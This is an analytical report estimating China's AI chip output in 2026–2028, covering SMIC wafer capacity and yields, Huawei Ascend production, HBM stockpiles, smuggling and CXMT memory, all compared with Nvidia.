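At 0.5 defects, SMIC could run a decent phone-chip business but would have almost no 910C dies to sell. According to Epoch AI, Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR, one version of the 950, by March 2026. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), which argued that month that low yields would make N+3 unviable for data center chips, therefore now looks too pessimistic. In May, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) discussed getting around low yields by using smaller dies with advanced packaging, which is how the 950 is made.

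Reported yields for the older chips are close to the illustrative figure. Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to reach 30% by the end of 2025, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. Wccftech also reports a Mizuho estimate of about 30% for the Ascend 910 series. For a 665 mm² die, a 30% yield implies 0.18 defects per square centimeter. The chip designer Cambricon has a lower yield of 20%, according to Tom's Hardware. The formula assumes that any defect ruins a die, but designers can often disable the damaged part and sell the rest, so a 30% yield could also mean a somewhat higher defect density.

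### How many wafers SMIC can process

Estimates of China's advanced capacity differ by more than a factor of two, partly because they count different things.

| Estimate (wafers a month) | Covers | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | SMIC, 7 nm and below | 45,000 at year-end | 60,000 | 80,000 in 2027 |
| Nikkei Asia, February 2026 | China, 7 nm and 5 nm class | | under 20,000 | 100,000 (target for 2027–28) |
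| UBS, early 2026 | China, 28 nm and below | 30,000–50,000 | 50,000–60,000 or more | 150,000–160,000 (target for end of 2027) |

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) called their SemiAnalysis forecast conservative in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Nikkei's much lower figure comes from two unnamed people quoted in Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* reports the UBS figures and notes that they include older processes. SMIC's 7 nm output must therefore be considerably lower than those figures, which favors Nikkei's figure for 2025.

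Idle machines may explain part of the disagreement. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told analysts in early 2026 that the company had bought some key equipment before the supporting tools and might not be able to form production lines with that equipment that year. An estimate based on equipment purchases would include those machines, unlike an estimate of actual output.

China is unlikely to reach the target on time unless companies other than SMIC build much of the capacity. TrendForce puts SMIC's total capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.059 million 200 mm wafers a month, equivalent to about 470,000 at 300 mm. Zhao expected to add around 40,000 of the larger wafers a month in 2026, across all processes. Going from under 20,000 advanced wafers a month to 100,000 in one year would take twice that increase, and doing it over two years would take all of it each year. SMIC also planned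 to keep capital spending roughly flat at about $8.1 billion. The further 500,000 wafers that one of Nikkei's sources mentioned for 2030 look even less likely.

SMIC's recent results don't show how many AI processors it can make. Its factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and it raised its prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Revenue then rose to a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*). Zhao credited demand for AI-related chips, but the examples he gave were power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, which SMIC can make on older production lines.

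The table below shows how many Ascend 950s SMIC could make from a given number of wafers, before losses in packaging. The lowest row uses Morgan Stanley's estimate of SMIC's AI chip production in 2025, which is 7,000 wafers a month.

| Wafers a month, all for the Ascend 950 | Chips a year at 0.2 defects per cm² | Chips a year at 0.5 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 23 million (11.6 million H100e) | 7.0 million (3.5 million H100e) |
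| 20,000 | 7.7 million (3.9 million H100e) | 2.3 million (1.2 million H100e) |
| 7,000 | 2.7 million (1.4 million H100e) | 0.8 million (0.4 million H100e) |

Even in the most favorable case, with SemiAnalysis's capacity figure, few defects and no phone chips, SMIC could make only half as much AI computing power as Nvidia, which makes 23 million H100e in 2026. With Nikkei's capacity figure, SMIC could make 5 to 17% as much as Nvidia.

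Huawei's needs are far smaller. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 includes about 1.07 million Ascend 950s. Making their dies would take about 2,800 wafers a month at 0.2 defects, or 9,200 at 0.5. Both figures are less than half of even Nikkei's 20,000 wafers, so the supply of logic dies does not limit Huawei this year.

Patel and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2025, although one of their figures cannot be right. They write that 20,000 wafers a month or fewer would produce millions of Ascend dies a month, but 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million of the 665 mm² dies, even if none are defective. At 21 good dies per wafer, 20,000 wafers a month would produce about 5 million dies a year, so Patel and colleagues probably meant millions a year.

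### The dies that TSMC made

Before the 950, Huawei may not have needed many AI dies from SMIC. TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020 because of US controls, but Huawei kept getting TSMC dies through shell companies. Patel and colleagues estimate that it got more than 2.9 million, higher than the estimate Blablová and Rahman cite. The same die works in the 910B, which contains one, and the 910C, which contains two.

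Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. The 2024 chips needed between 0.5 and 0.8 million dies, and the 2025 chips needed about 1.5 million. TSMC's 2.9 million dies could have supplied every Ascend chip in both years, with 0.7 to 0.9 million left over. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make another 430,000 910Cs in 2026, which need 860,000 dies, so the remaining dies would roughly cover those too.

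The match fits McGuire's view that SMIC made few or none of these chips, and Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC dies in the 910C. But the match doesn't prove that SMIC made none, because Patel and colleagues count dies from both manufacturers in their totals, and some of TSMC's dies probably failed during packaging.

The main evidence on the other side is Patel and colleagues' forecast that SMIC would produce about 2.5 million dies in 2025, enough for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. Morgan Stanley's figure of 7,000 wafers a month would give about 1.8 million dies a year at 21 good dies per wafer. If SMIC made that many, most must be in storage, because Huawei shipped far too few chips to use both these dies and TSMC's. Patel and colleagues do expect some to go unused for lack of memory.

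In September 2025, Patel and colleagues thought the TSMC dies would run out within nine months, and in Epoch AI's model Huawei uses up its stockpile in 2026. The Ascend 950 is therefore the first Huawei AI chip whose sales will show how many SMIC can make. Huawei may still get other parts from TSMC. Patel and colleagues believe it uses shell companies to obtain network switches and a server processor made on TSMC's 5 nm process. Every wafer that TSMC supplies this way lets SMIC use one of its own for something else.

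### Who gets SMIC's wafers

If Huawei's AI chips need so few wafers, something else must explain the widespread reports of a capacity shortage at SMIC. Phone chips are part of the explanation. Patel and colleagues write that SMIC gave a fairly low share of its capacity to Ascend dies because smaller phone processors made better business sense at its yields.

That reasoning looks weaker for the Ascend 950. At the $20,000 Epoch AI assumes for the better version, the 32 chips from one wafer would sell for about $640,000. A wafer's 339 phone processors would have to be worth almost $1,900 each to match that, which is more than most phones cost. But an AI die is worth little without memory, so phone chips are a sensible use of wafers that Huawei couldn't turn into finished AI chips. If memory became plentiful, Huawei could shift those wafers to AI. China would still have phones, because Xiaomi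 and Oppo can buy processors made by TSMC.

The other demand comes from Huawei's Chinese rivals. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider SMIC's capacity a more immediate constraint on them than their ability to design chips. ChinaTalk's count from spring 2026 shows how small most of them are:

| Designer | Chips to date | H100e |
|---|---|---|
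| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 |
| Iluvatar, Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren | 115,000 | 21,700 |

These nine companies have sold almost 1.2 million chips, nearly as many as Huawei's 1.25 million, but their chips provide less than a third as much compute in total. Their past sales don't show how much SMIC can make for them. An executive at a Chinese chip designer told Nikkei Asia that such companies used to rely on TSMC or Samsung by default and have now all turned to Chinese manufacturers.

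Cambricon has the most ambitious plans. Tom's Hardware reports that it is aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, nearly three times its total previous sales. Only one in five of its dies works, so it needs more than twice as many wafers as it would at the 45% yield assumed for Huawei, for dies of the same size. TrendForce reported that mass production of Cambricon's next chip, the Siyuan 690, might slip to the second half of 2026. If it does, few of those chips would reach customers before 2027, because production takes eight months.

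Nikkei's sources say that central and local governments help allocate advanced wafer capacity, with Huawei first, followed by Cambricon, T-Head and the server maker Sugon. Because a larger allocation for one company comes partly at the expense of the others, adding their production targets together would overstate what China can make.

### Huawei's own factories

Huawei is trying to reduce its dependence on SMIC by building its own factories. According to Patel and colleagues, its spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. It also created an equipment company, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) describes an alleged network of 11 factories that Huawei runs behind state-owned fronts. Huawei denies that the network exists.

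Later evidence doesn't support the reports, cited by Patel and colleagues in 2025, that these factories could together produce more than SMIC by 2026. In February 2026, Nikkei described PengXinWei, one of the Huawei-linked companies, as a base for research and pilot lines. Another, Dongguan Guangmao, was still aiming to make chips more advanced than 10 nm. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei is adding two dedicated plants that could exceed the current output of comparable SMIC lines, but only once they are fully running.

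Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, may soon be able to make AI processors too. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 manufacturing processes to Hua Hong's group because the government told it to. Heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* forecasts several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 5,000 wafers a month would be enough for about 1.9 million Ascend 950s a year, although a factory new to the process would probably have many more defects. Hua Hong's entry makes it harder to restrict China's output with rules aimed only at SMIC.

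### What equipment China can still buy

Besides the ban on EUV machines, China faces restrictions on the most advanced immersion machines, the DUV equipment that prints the finest lines, according to Nikkei. SMIC is on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist. For much other equipment, the US rules depend on whether a factory makes advanced chips, so a plant that makes older chips may be allowed to buy a tool that an advanced plant can't. Washington also restricts the software used to design advanced chips. Huawei and its partners have developed their own design tools and used them for several phone processors.

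Chinese chipmakers can still buy a lot of useful equipment under these restrictions. Patel and colleagues reported in September 2025 that Chinese buyers, including certain SMIC plants, could still get the NXT:1980, an immersion machine from the Dutch manufacturer ASML that can make 7 nm-class chips. Washington generally exempts Dutch and Japanese companies from its equipment rules because their governments have their own. Those governments often adopt new US restrictions six months late or not at all, and Chinese companies use the delay to order years' worth of machines. Many important suppliers get well over 40% of their revenue from China.

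Restricted machines can also reach advanced factories indirectly. The Dutch and Japanese rules don't match American controls on re-exports, so equipment can go through a third country. A company that can't buy a complete machine may also be able to buy parts for one, such as vacuum valves from Switzerland. SMIC has obtained American deposition tools, which lay down the thin films that multi-patterning requires, according to a CSIS study described in Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*.

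In September 2026, Huawei said that its newest phone processor had no US-made components (Amir, 2026, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made components*). Such a chip can still come from a factory that uses many American machines, so Huawei's claims of independence need careful reading.

Lithography machines are the hardest equipment for China to replace. A Bernstein analyst told Nikkei that Chinese toolmakers had made meaningful progress in all other equipment. TransMedia's *Esta es la empresa china que ya tiene la codiciada máquina* (2026) reports that a Shanghai company began small-scale production of an entirely Chinese immersion DUV machine in July, with Huawei as the first customer. Even if the report is right, the new machine has to print millions of dies with few defects before it can replace ASML's, and a Chinese EUV machine is further away. SMIC's output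 in 2027 will depend mainly on foreign machines it already owns or can still import.

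## How much does a shortage of memory limit Huawei's output?

A shortage of memory may reduce the computing power Huawei produces in 2026 by up to three-quarters. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough high-bandwidth memory for every logic die SMIC could produce. Those chips would equal about 3.9 million Nvidia H100s, while Epoch AI's median estimate of Huawei's actual output is equal to 880,000. If Nikkei's lower figure for SMIC's capacity is right and the defect rate is high, the dies would provide the equivalent of only about 1.2 million H100s, and the shortage would reduce Huawei's output much less. Under either estimate, Huawei would be far behind Nvidia's 23 million even with unlimited memory.

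China's trade negotiators also seem to regard memory as the more urgent problem. According to Patel and colleagues, the negotiators asked Washington in 2025 to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

### Stacking memory

The dies in an HBM stack are DRAM, the working memory found in every computer. To make a stack, a manufacturer etches deep holes into a DRAM wafer and fills them with copper, which carries signals and power between the layers. It then glues the wafer to a carrier for support, grinds it down to about 50 microns thick, cuts it into dies and joins eight or twelve of them with tiny solder bumps.

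One bad layer can ruin a stack, so a small failure rate per layer becomes a large one per stack. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, has a yield of 20 to 30% on HBM3E, the generation that earned most HBM revenue in mid-2026. SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, gets about 70%, according to two unnamed people in Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). If these are yields for eight-layer stacks whose layers fail independently, CXMT makes a good layer 82 to 86% of the time and SK Hynix about 96%. CXMT would have to cut its failures per layer by around 70% to match SK Hynix.

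CXMT has plenty of ordinary DRAM. It earned 10% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, making it the fourth-largest supplier. To turn DRAM into HBM, it needs equipment to make holes through the dies and stack them, and export controls cover that equipment unevenly. According to Epoch AI, the tools that fill the holes with copper are controlled, but most tools for cutting, aligning and bonding dies are not. Tokyo Electron can sell China etching machines that its American competitor Lam Research can't. Patel and colleagues say that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, and that older bonding machines can replace the restricted ones if they run more slowly. Low yields and the time needed to convert production lines are therefore probably bigger obstacles than any single missing machine.

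### What a processor loses without fast memory

An AI model answers a user in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. In the second, called decode, the chip generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it has to read the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) from memory again.

The Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's newest chip with HBM, can read 4 trillion bytes and do 1,000 trillion 8-bit calculations a second, or 250 calculations for each byte it reads. A weight stored in 8 bits takes up one byte and needs only about two calculations per token, so a chip serving one user at a time would use less than 1% of its arithmetic capacity.

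Operators get around this by generating answers for many users at once, so that the chip can use each weight it reads for all of them. The 950DT would need about 125 simultaneous users to keep its logic dies busy. The 950PR has the same logic dies but reads only 1.6 trillion bytes a second, so it would need more than 300. Each chip also has to read a separate record of each user's conversation, and grouping users doesn't reduce that work. When memory speed is the limit, the 950PR writes text at 40% of the 950DT's speed. It does much better at prefill, because it can use each weight for all the thousands of tokens in a long prompt.

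Huawei's 950DT card has the same logic dies as the 950PR but faster memory, and its indicated price is about three times as high. The 950PR sells for more than 80,000 yuan (about $12,000), and the indicated price of the 950DT is above 250,000 yuan ($37,000), according to Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026).

Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses memory similar to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type that CXMT already makes in large quantities. Its evidence includes a purported photograph of the chip, in which the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. In 2025, Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for running leading models at scale. Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill only, which partly meets that objection, but a data center that uses it still needs other chips with HBM to generate the answers.

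### The foreign stockpile

The US announced its controls on HBM on December 2, 2024 and required full compliance by December 31. Buyers had expected the rule for months. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks sold to China by all suppliers. Samsung sold 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the deadline. The rule probably covers HBM2E, although Patel and colleagues describe it as covering only more advanced memory. Most of the stockpile was HBM2E, and buyers would not have needed to rush those purchases if HBM2E were exempt.

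An Ascend 910C needs eight 16 GB stacks of memory, so the stockpile of 13 million stacks was enough for about 1.6 million chips. To estimate how much remained at the start of 2026, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stockpile, or 166 million GB. Huawei used about 122 million GB in late 2024 and 2025, if a fifth of its chips failed in packaging. The remaining 45 million GB would be enough for 280,000 more working 910Cs at a similar failure rate.

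This figure is sensitive to Huawei's share of the stacks because it is a small difference between two large numbers. Huawei had enough left for 410,000 chips if it got 90% of the stacks, but only 150,000 if it got 70%. Epoch AI adds 150,000 chips for HBM smuggled in 2025, which brings its estimate of 910C production in 2026 to 430,000 and uses up the stockpile.

### The 1.5 million chips of 2026

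Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output by adding up the number of chips that each source of memory can support. XMC, in the third row below, is a smaller Chinese memory maker. The H100e figures are based on the chips' rated speeds, and rounding makes their sum slightly lower than Epoch AI's total.

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably similar to LPDDR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
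| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Only about a seventh of this compute depends on Chinese HBM. The largest row is based on Huawei's reported plan to ship 750,000 of the 950PR. Broker research quoted on November 30 in *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, gives the same target and describes the chip as in volume production. That makes the number plausible, but even late in the year it is still a target rather than a count of finished chips.

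News from the autumn suggests that the estimate for the 950DT is too high. 中财网 expects volume supply only at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and says the limit is production capacity rather than demand. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on November 25 that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. According to Reuters, CXMT expected in late October to begin limited production of HBM3E within two months. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip, so the memory for 2026 chips should have entered production by about July.

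If Huawei shipped no 950DTs in 2026, its output would fall to about 710,000 H100e. That would be 3% of Nvidia's output, compared with almost 4% in Epoch AI's estimate.

### The gap with Chinese HBM alone

Epoch AI also models what Huawei could make with only Chinese HBM, since the stockpile will run out and smuggling may not last. It starts with SemiAnalysis's estimates of the wafers CXMT devotes to HBM, which rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. These are year-end rates, so the average for each year is lower. Adjusting for this and for the five-month delay cuts the 2026 estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

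Epoch AI assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. It also assumes that Huawei gets all of XMC's HBM, and that XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT.

By a rough calculation, the result is consistent with the yields reported in October. Twelve months at 30,000 wafers a month would be 360,000 wafers, or about 90,000 after the two adjustments. Huawei's share, including XMC's output, is about 77,000. The 240,000 chips need four stacks each, so each wafer must provide 12 to 13 usable stacks. If a memory die measures 120 to 160 mm², a wafer has room for about 50 to 65 eight-layer stacks. The overall yield would then be about 19 to 26%, close to the 20 to 30% at CXMT.

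For Nvidia, Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's figures for worldwide HBM production and assumes that Nvidia gets 52% of it in 2026 and 44% in 2028. The gap between the two companies is the product of two ratios:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | about 200 times | about 100 times |

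The first ratio shrinks because CXMT makes more HBM and wastes less of it. The second grows because Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output would rise from about 120,000 H100e in 2026 to just under 1 million in 2028, while Nvidia's would approach 100 million.

The 200-fold gap makes China look weaker than it is, because it leaves out Huawei's 950PR chip, whose memory may also be Chinese. If those 750,000 chips are included, Huawei could make about 500,000 H100e in 2026 without foreign memory, and Nvidia's lead would be about 46-fold.

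The figure for 2028 depends heavily on how much memory Nvidia's Rubin Ultra chip will have. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB, although early reports said 1 TB and more recent ones suggest it could be as little as 192 GB. If Nvidia went back to 1 TB, the same supply of HBM would be enough for only a quarter as many chips, and the total gap would be closer to 25-fold than 100-fold. The gap stays above 20-fold even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

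Huawei could also put less memory in each chip. Epoch AI already assumes 96 GB in each 950DT in 2026, although Huawei's headline version has 144 GB. If Huawei makes only the larger version, the same HBM is enough for 160,000 chips instead of 240,000. Using less than 96 GB per chip would produce more compute from the same memory, but it would also require more logic dies, and SMIC's output could become the limit.

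Both sides of the comparison rely on SemiAnalysis's wafer estimates, which outsiders cannot check. An error in CXMT's figure would matter little in 2026, because twice as much Chinese HBM would add 120,000 H100e and bring Huawei's total to 1 million, only about 4% of Nvidia's. It would matter more in 2028, when the stockpile is gone. The autumn news suggests CXMT is more likely to be late than early. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities, and Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* gives 2027 as a possible date for mass production. If the expansion runs a year late, CXMT will end 2028 with 55,000 HBM wafers a month, just over half the number Epoch AI uses.

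CXMT's memory is also slower than its name suggests. One of Reuters' sources said it performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3, in tests. Samsung was already selling HBM4 in July.

Huawei says it uses memory of its own design in the 950 series, but it hasn't disclosed where or how that memory is made. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Huawei plans to present a conference paper in February 2027 on a memory design whose connection to the processor is twice as wide as the HBM4 standard's. The design bonds five whole wafers together before cutting them into stacks. Manufacturers that stack individual dies can test them first and discard bad ones, but when they bond whole wafers, one bad die ruins its whole stack. If 90% of the dies in each layer worked, only 59% of the five-layer stacks would. The wider connection would help Huawei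 get more speed from Chinese memory, but a conference paper doesn't show that anyone can make the design in volume.

### Smuggled memory and rising prices

Smugglers exploit a gap in the 2024 rule. The US bans exports of HBM on its own, but it judges a finished chip package by its processor. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a report in The Information about a chip design firm that makes processors too weak for data centers. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to these processors and ship them to Hong Kong. Couriers carry the packages into mainland China, where workshops melt the solder, remove the memory and discard the processors. Many of the memory stacks crack or warp.

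According to a report based on anonymous dealers, Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run mostly on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. This suggests that Huawei does not expect to have enough Chinese memory in 2027. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim, in the broker research in 中财网, that Huawei has made a breakthrough in producing its own HBM. But the report gives no shipment volumes, and both Korean companies say they comply with export rules.

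Epoch AI estimates smuggling from the accounts of two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday. It treats unusually high revenue as sales of smuggled HBM and converts the money to gigabytes at $15 each. Patel and colleagues think this channel had closed by September 2025, after which revenue returned to normal. The memory in the 80,000 chips made with smuggled HBM would cost only about $115 million at that price, so even a fairly small undetected channel could double the estimate.

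The assumed price of $15 per gigabyte may also be out of date. A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that one unit of HBM3E cost several hundred dollars a year ago and costs about $4,000 now. If a unit is a stack of 24 or 36 GB, the price is now $110 to $170 per gigabyte. The $15 assumption fits the earlier price, but at the current price the same revenue would correspond to about a tenth as much memory.

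Epoch AI tests whether smuggling could close the gap by supposing that Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese suppliers. Huawei's output would then rise from just under 1 million H100e to about 11 million, or 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI calls smuggling that much HBM implausible because it would cost over $40 billion even at $15 per gigabyte. At November 2026 prices, it would cost roughly $300 billion to $440 billion.

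SMIC might also be unable to supply enough logic dies. If Huawei's 2028 chips deliver as much compute per wafer as the Ascend 950, and defects average 0.2 per square centimeter, producing 11 million H100e would take about 57,000 advanced wafers a month. That is nearly three times the capacity Nikkei reported for all of China in early 2026. SMIC would need most of its planned expansion and have to use it for Huawei's AI chips.

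Memory costs have already raised the price of Chinese AI chips. Reuters reported in September that Huawei had raised the 950DT's indicated price by 20 to 50% in two months, and that Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had raised their prices by 20 to 30%. The 910C's price rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000. The price of the 950PR, which uses slower memory, rose by about a third, which suggests that this memory has become more expensive too.

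These increases make Huawei's chips worse value than Epoch AI assumed. Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, assuming a price of $20,000 for the 950DT. At that price, the 950DT matches Nvidia's $40,000 B300 in memory speed per dollar. With the 950DT at $37,000, Nvidia offers over six times as much arithmetic per dollar and almost twice as much memory speed. Four smuggled memory stacks at $4,000 each would account for more than 40% of the 950DT's price.

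### Other ways to measure the gap

Because H100e ignores memory, Epoch AI also compares the total memory bandwidth, or how fast chips can move data to and from memory, of the chips each company makes. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei produces 1.4% as much bandwidth as Nvidia in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. All 1.5 million of Huawei's 2026 chips together have 5 to 6% of Nvidia's total bandwidth, compared with less than 4% of its arithmetic capacity.

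Epoch AI's model also covers only Huawei and Nvidia. If Huawei makes 80% of China's domestic AI compute, as Epoch AI assumes in its smuggling estimate, adding the other Chinese designers brings the 2026 total to about 1.1 million H100e. On the American side, Google's TPUs added about 3 million H100e in the second and third quarters alone. Including all these companies would therefore change the ratio only slightly.

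The other Chinese designers also need HBM. Cambricon's 690 carries 196 GB of HBM3, according to Guohai Securities research quoted in 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*. The 690 provides about 30% less compute per gigabyte than Huawei's 950DT with 96 GB, so China's total compute falls slightly when memory goes to Cambricon instead of Huawei. Cambricon seems to be struggling to get enough parts. Its latest sales fell short of expectations as chip supply tightened, according to Popa (2026) in *CXMT to start AI memory production*.

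### Competing forecasts

Forecasts of Huawei's 2026 output range from about 250,000 chips to 1.5 million, mostly because of different assumptions about memory. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. That is close to Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. The totals differ because of the stockpile, smuggling and the 950PR.

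Bloomberg's forecast is in between. Huawei aimed to make about 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized in Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. At two dies per chip, that is at most 800,000 chips, which at the 910C's speed would provide about 620,000 H100e, or 2.7% of Nvidia's output.

The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, which matches Epoch AI's figure. The match gives Epoch AI's total less support than an independent figure would, because half of that total also comes from Huawei's plans. Epoch AI also puts Huawei's compute at just under 4% of Nvidia's, between McGuire's figures of 5% for 2025 and 2% for 2027.

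If Epoch AI is right about 2026, Patel and colleagues were wrong to expect Huawei to make fewer chips that year than in 2025. They thought foreign HBM would run out by the end of 2025, and assumed no further smuggling. But the stockpile lasted longer, and Huawei designed a chip that doesn't need HBM.

Huawei faces a similar drop in 2027, when it can no longer make 910Cs from the stockpile. It would need about 650,000 more 950DTs to replace their compute. If CXMT expands steadily along SemiAnalysis's path, the number of HBM wafers that end up in finished chips will roughly quadruple in 2027, which would be just enough. If CXMT falls even a few months behind, Huawei may produce less compute in 2027 than in 2026, unless it gets more smuggled memory or sells more chips like the 950PR.

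## Can larger clusters and better software make up for weaker chips?

Larger clusters and better software can bring the computing power Huawei's chips deliver closer to their theoretical peak, but not above it. Nvidia's estimated 25-fold lead in 2026 is based on peak speeds, so it already assumes that Huawei's networks and software are as good as Nvidia's. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and Huawei's seem to lose more time than Nvidia's when training models. Huawei's chips do better at running finished models, because memory speed then matters more than arithmetic speed.

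### Comparing single chips

| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,980 | about 5,000 | – |
| 4-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | 2,000 | 2,000 | none | 13,500 | about 35,000 |
| Memory speed (trillion bytes per second) | 1.6 | 4 | 3.4 | 8 | 22 |
| Price | $12,000 | $37,000 | $20,000–25,000 (2024) | $40,000 | – |

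Huawei's newest chip has half the arithmetic speed of the H100, and how far it trails the B300 depends on the number format. According to Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, the B300 is almost seven times as fast with 4-bit numbers, but only about five times as fast when both chips use the same longer format. DeepSeek trains its models with 8-bit numbers, so the fivefold gap is the better guide to training.

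The 950PR is much better value than the 950DT. Per dollar, a B300 offers about twice the arithmetic and 1.5 times the memory speed of a 950PR, but more than six times the arithmetic of a 950DT.

Epoch AI expects the gap in 4-bit performance to reach about 17.5-fold in 2027, as Nvidia moves to Rubin. That figure seems to compare Rubin with Huawei's Ascend 950. Huawei plans to launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), and its roadmap calls for that generation to double performance. That would narrow the gap with Rubin to about ninefold, but scarce memory may limit how many of the new chips Huawei can make.

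Some of Huawei's chips also fall short of the advertised speeds. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), another SemiAnalysis study, found many versions of the 950 with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory. Shan and Patel think this is because only a fraction of the dies and memory stacks meet Huawei's target, although some versions may exist only for testing. Nvidia also sorts its logic dies by quality, but Huawei sorts the memory too and pairs weaker memory with weaker dies.

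### Joining chips into one machine

Large AI models run on many chips that constantly exchange intermediate results. Manufacturers therefore connect groups of chips with a network much faster than the one that links the rest of the data center. Nvidia connects 72 chips this way in a single rack. Huawei makes up for its weaker chips by connecting them in much larger groups.

| System | Chips | Speed at which each chip can send data (trillion bytes per second) | Full speed between any two chips? |
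|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD (due in late 2026) | 8,192 | 1.0 | No |

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips with a combined theoretical speed of about 300 H100e, compared with about 180 for 72 B300s. But it needs more than five times as many chips and much more electricity. Huawei engineers describe its design in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Twelve racks hold the chips and four hold only switches. Each server of eight chips has as much bandwidth to the rest of the machine as it has internally, so all the chips can send data at full speed at once. The engineers report that bandwidth between servers is less than 3% below bandwidth within a server.

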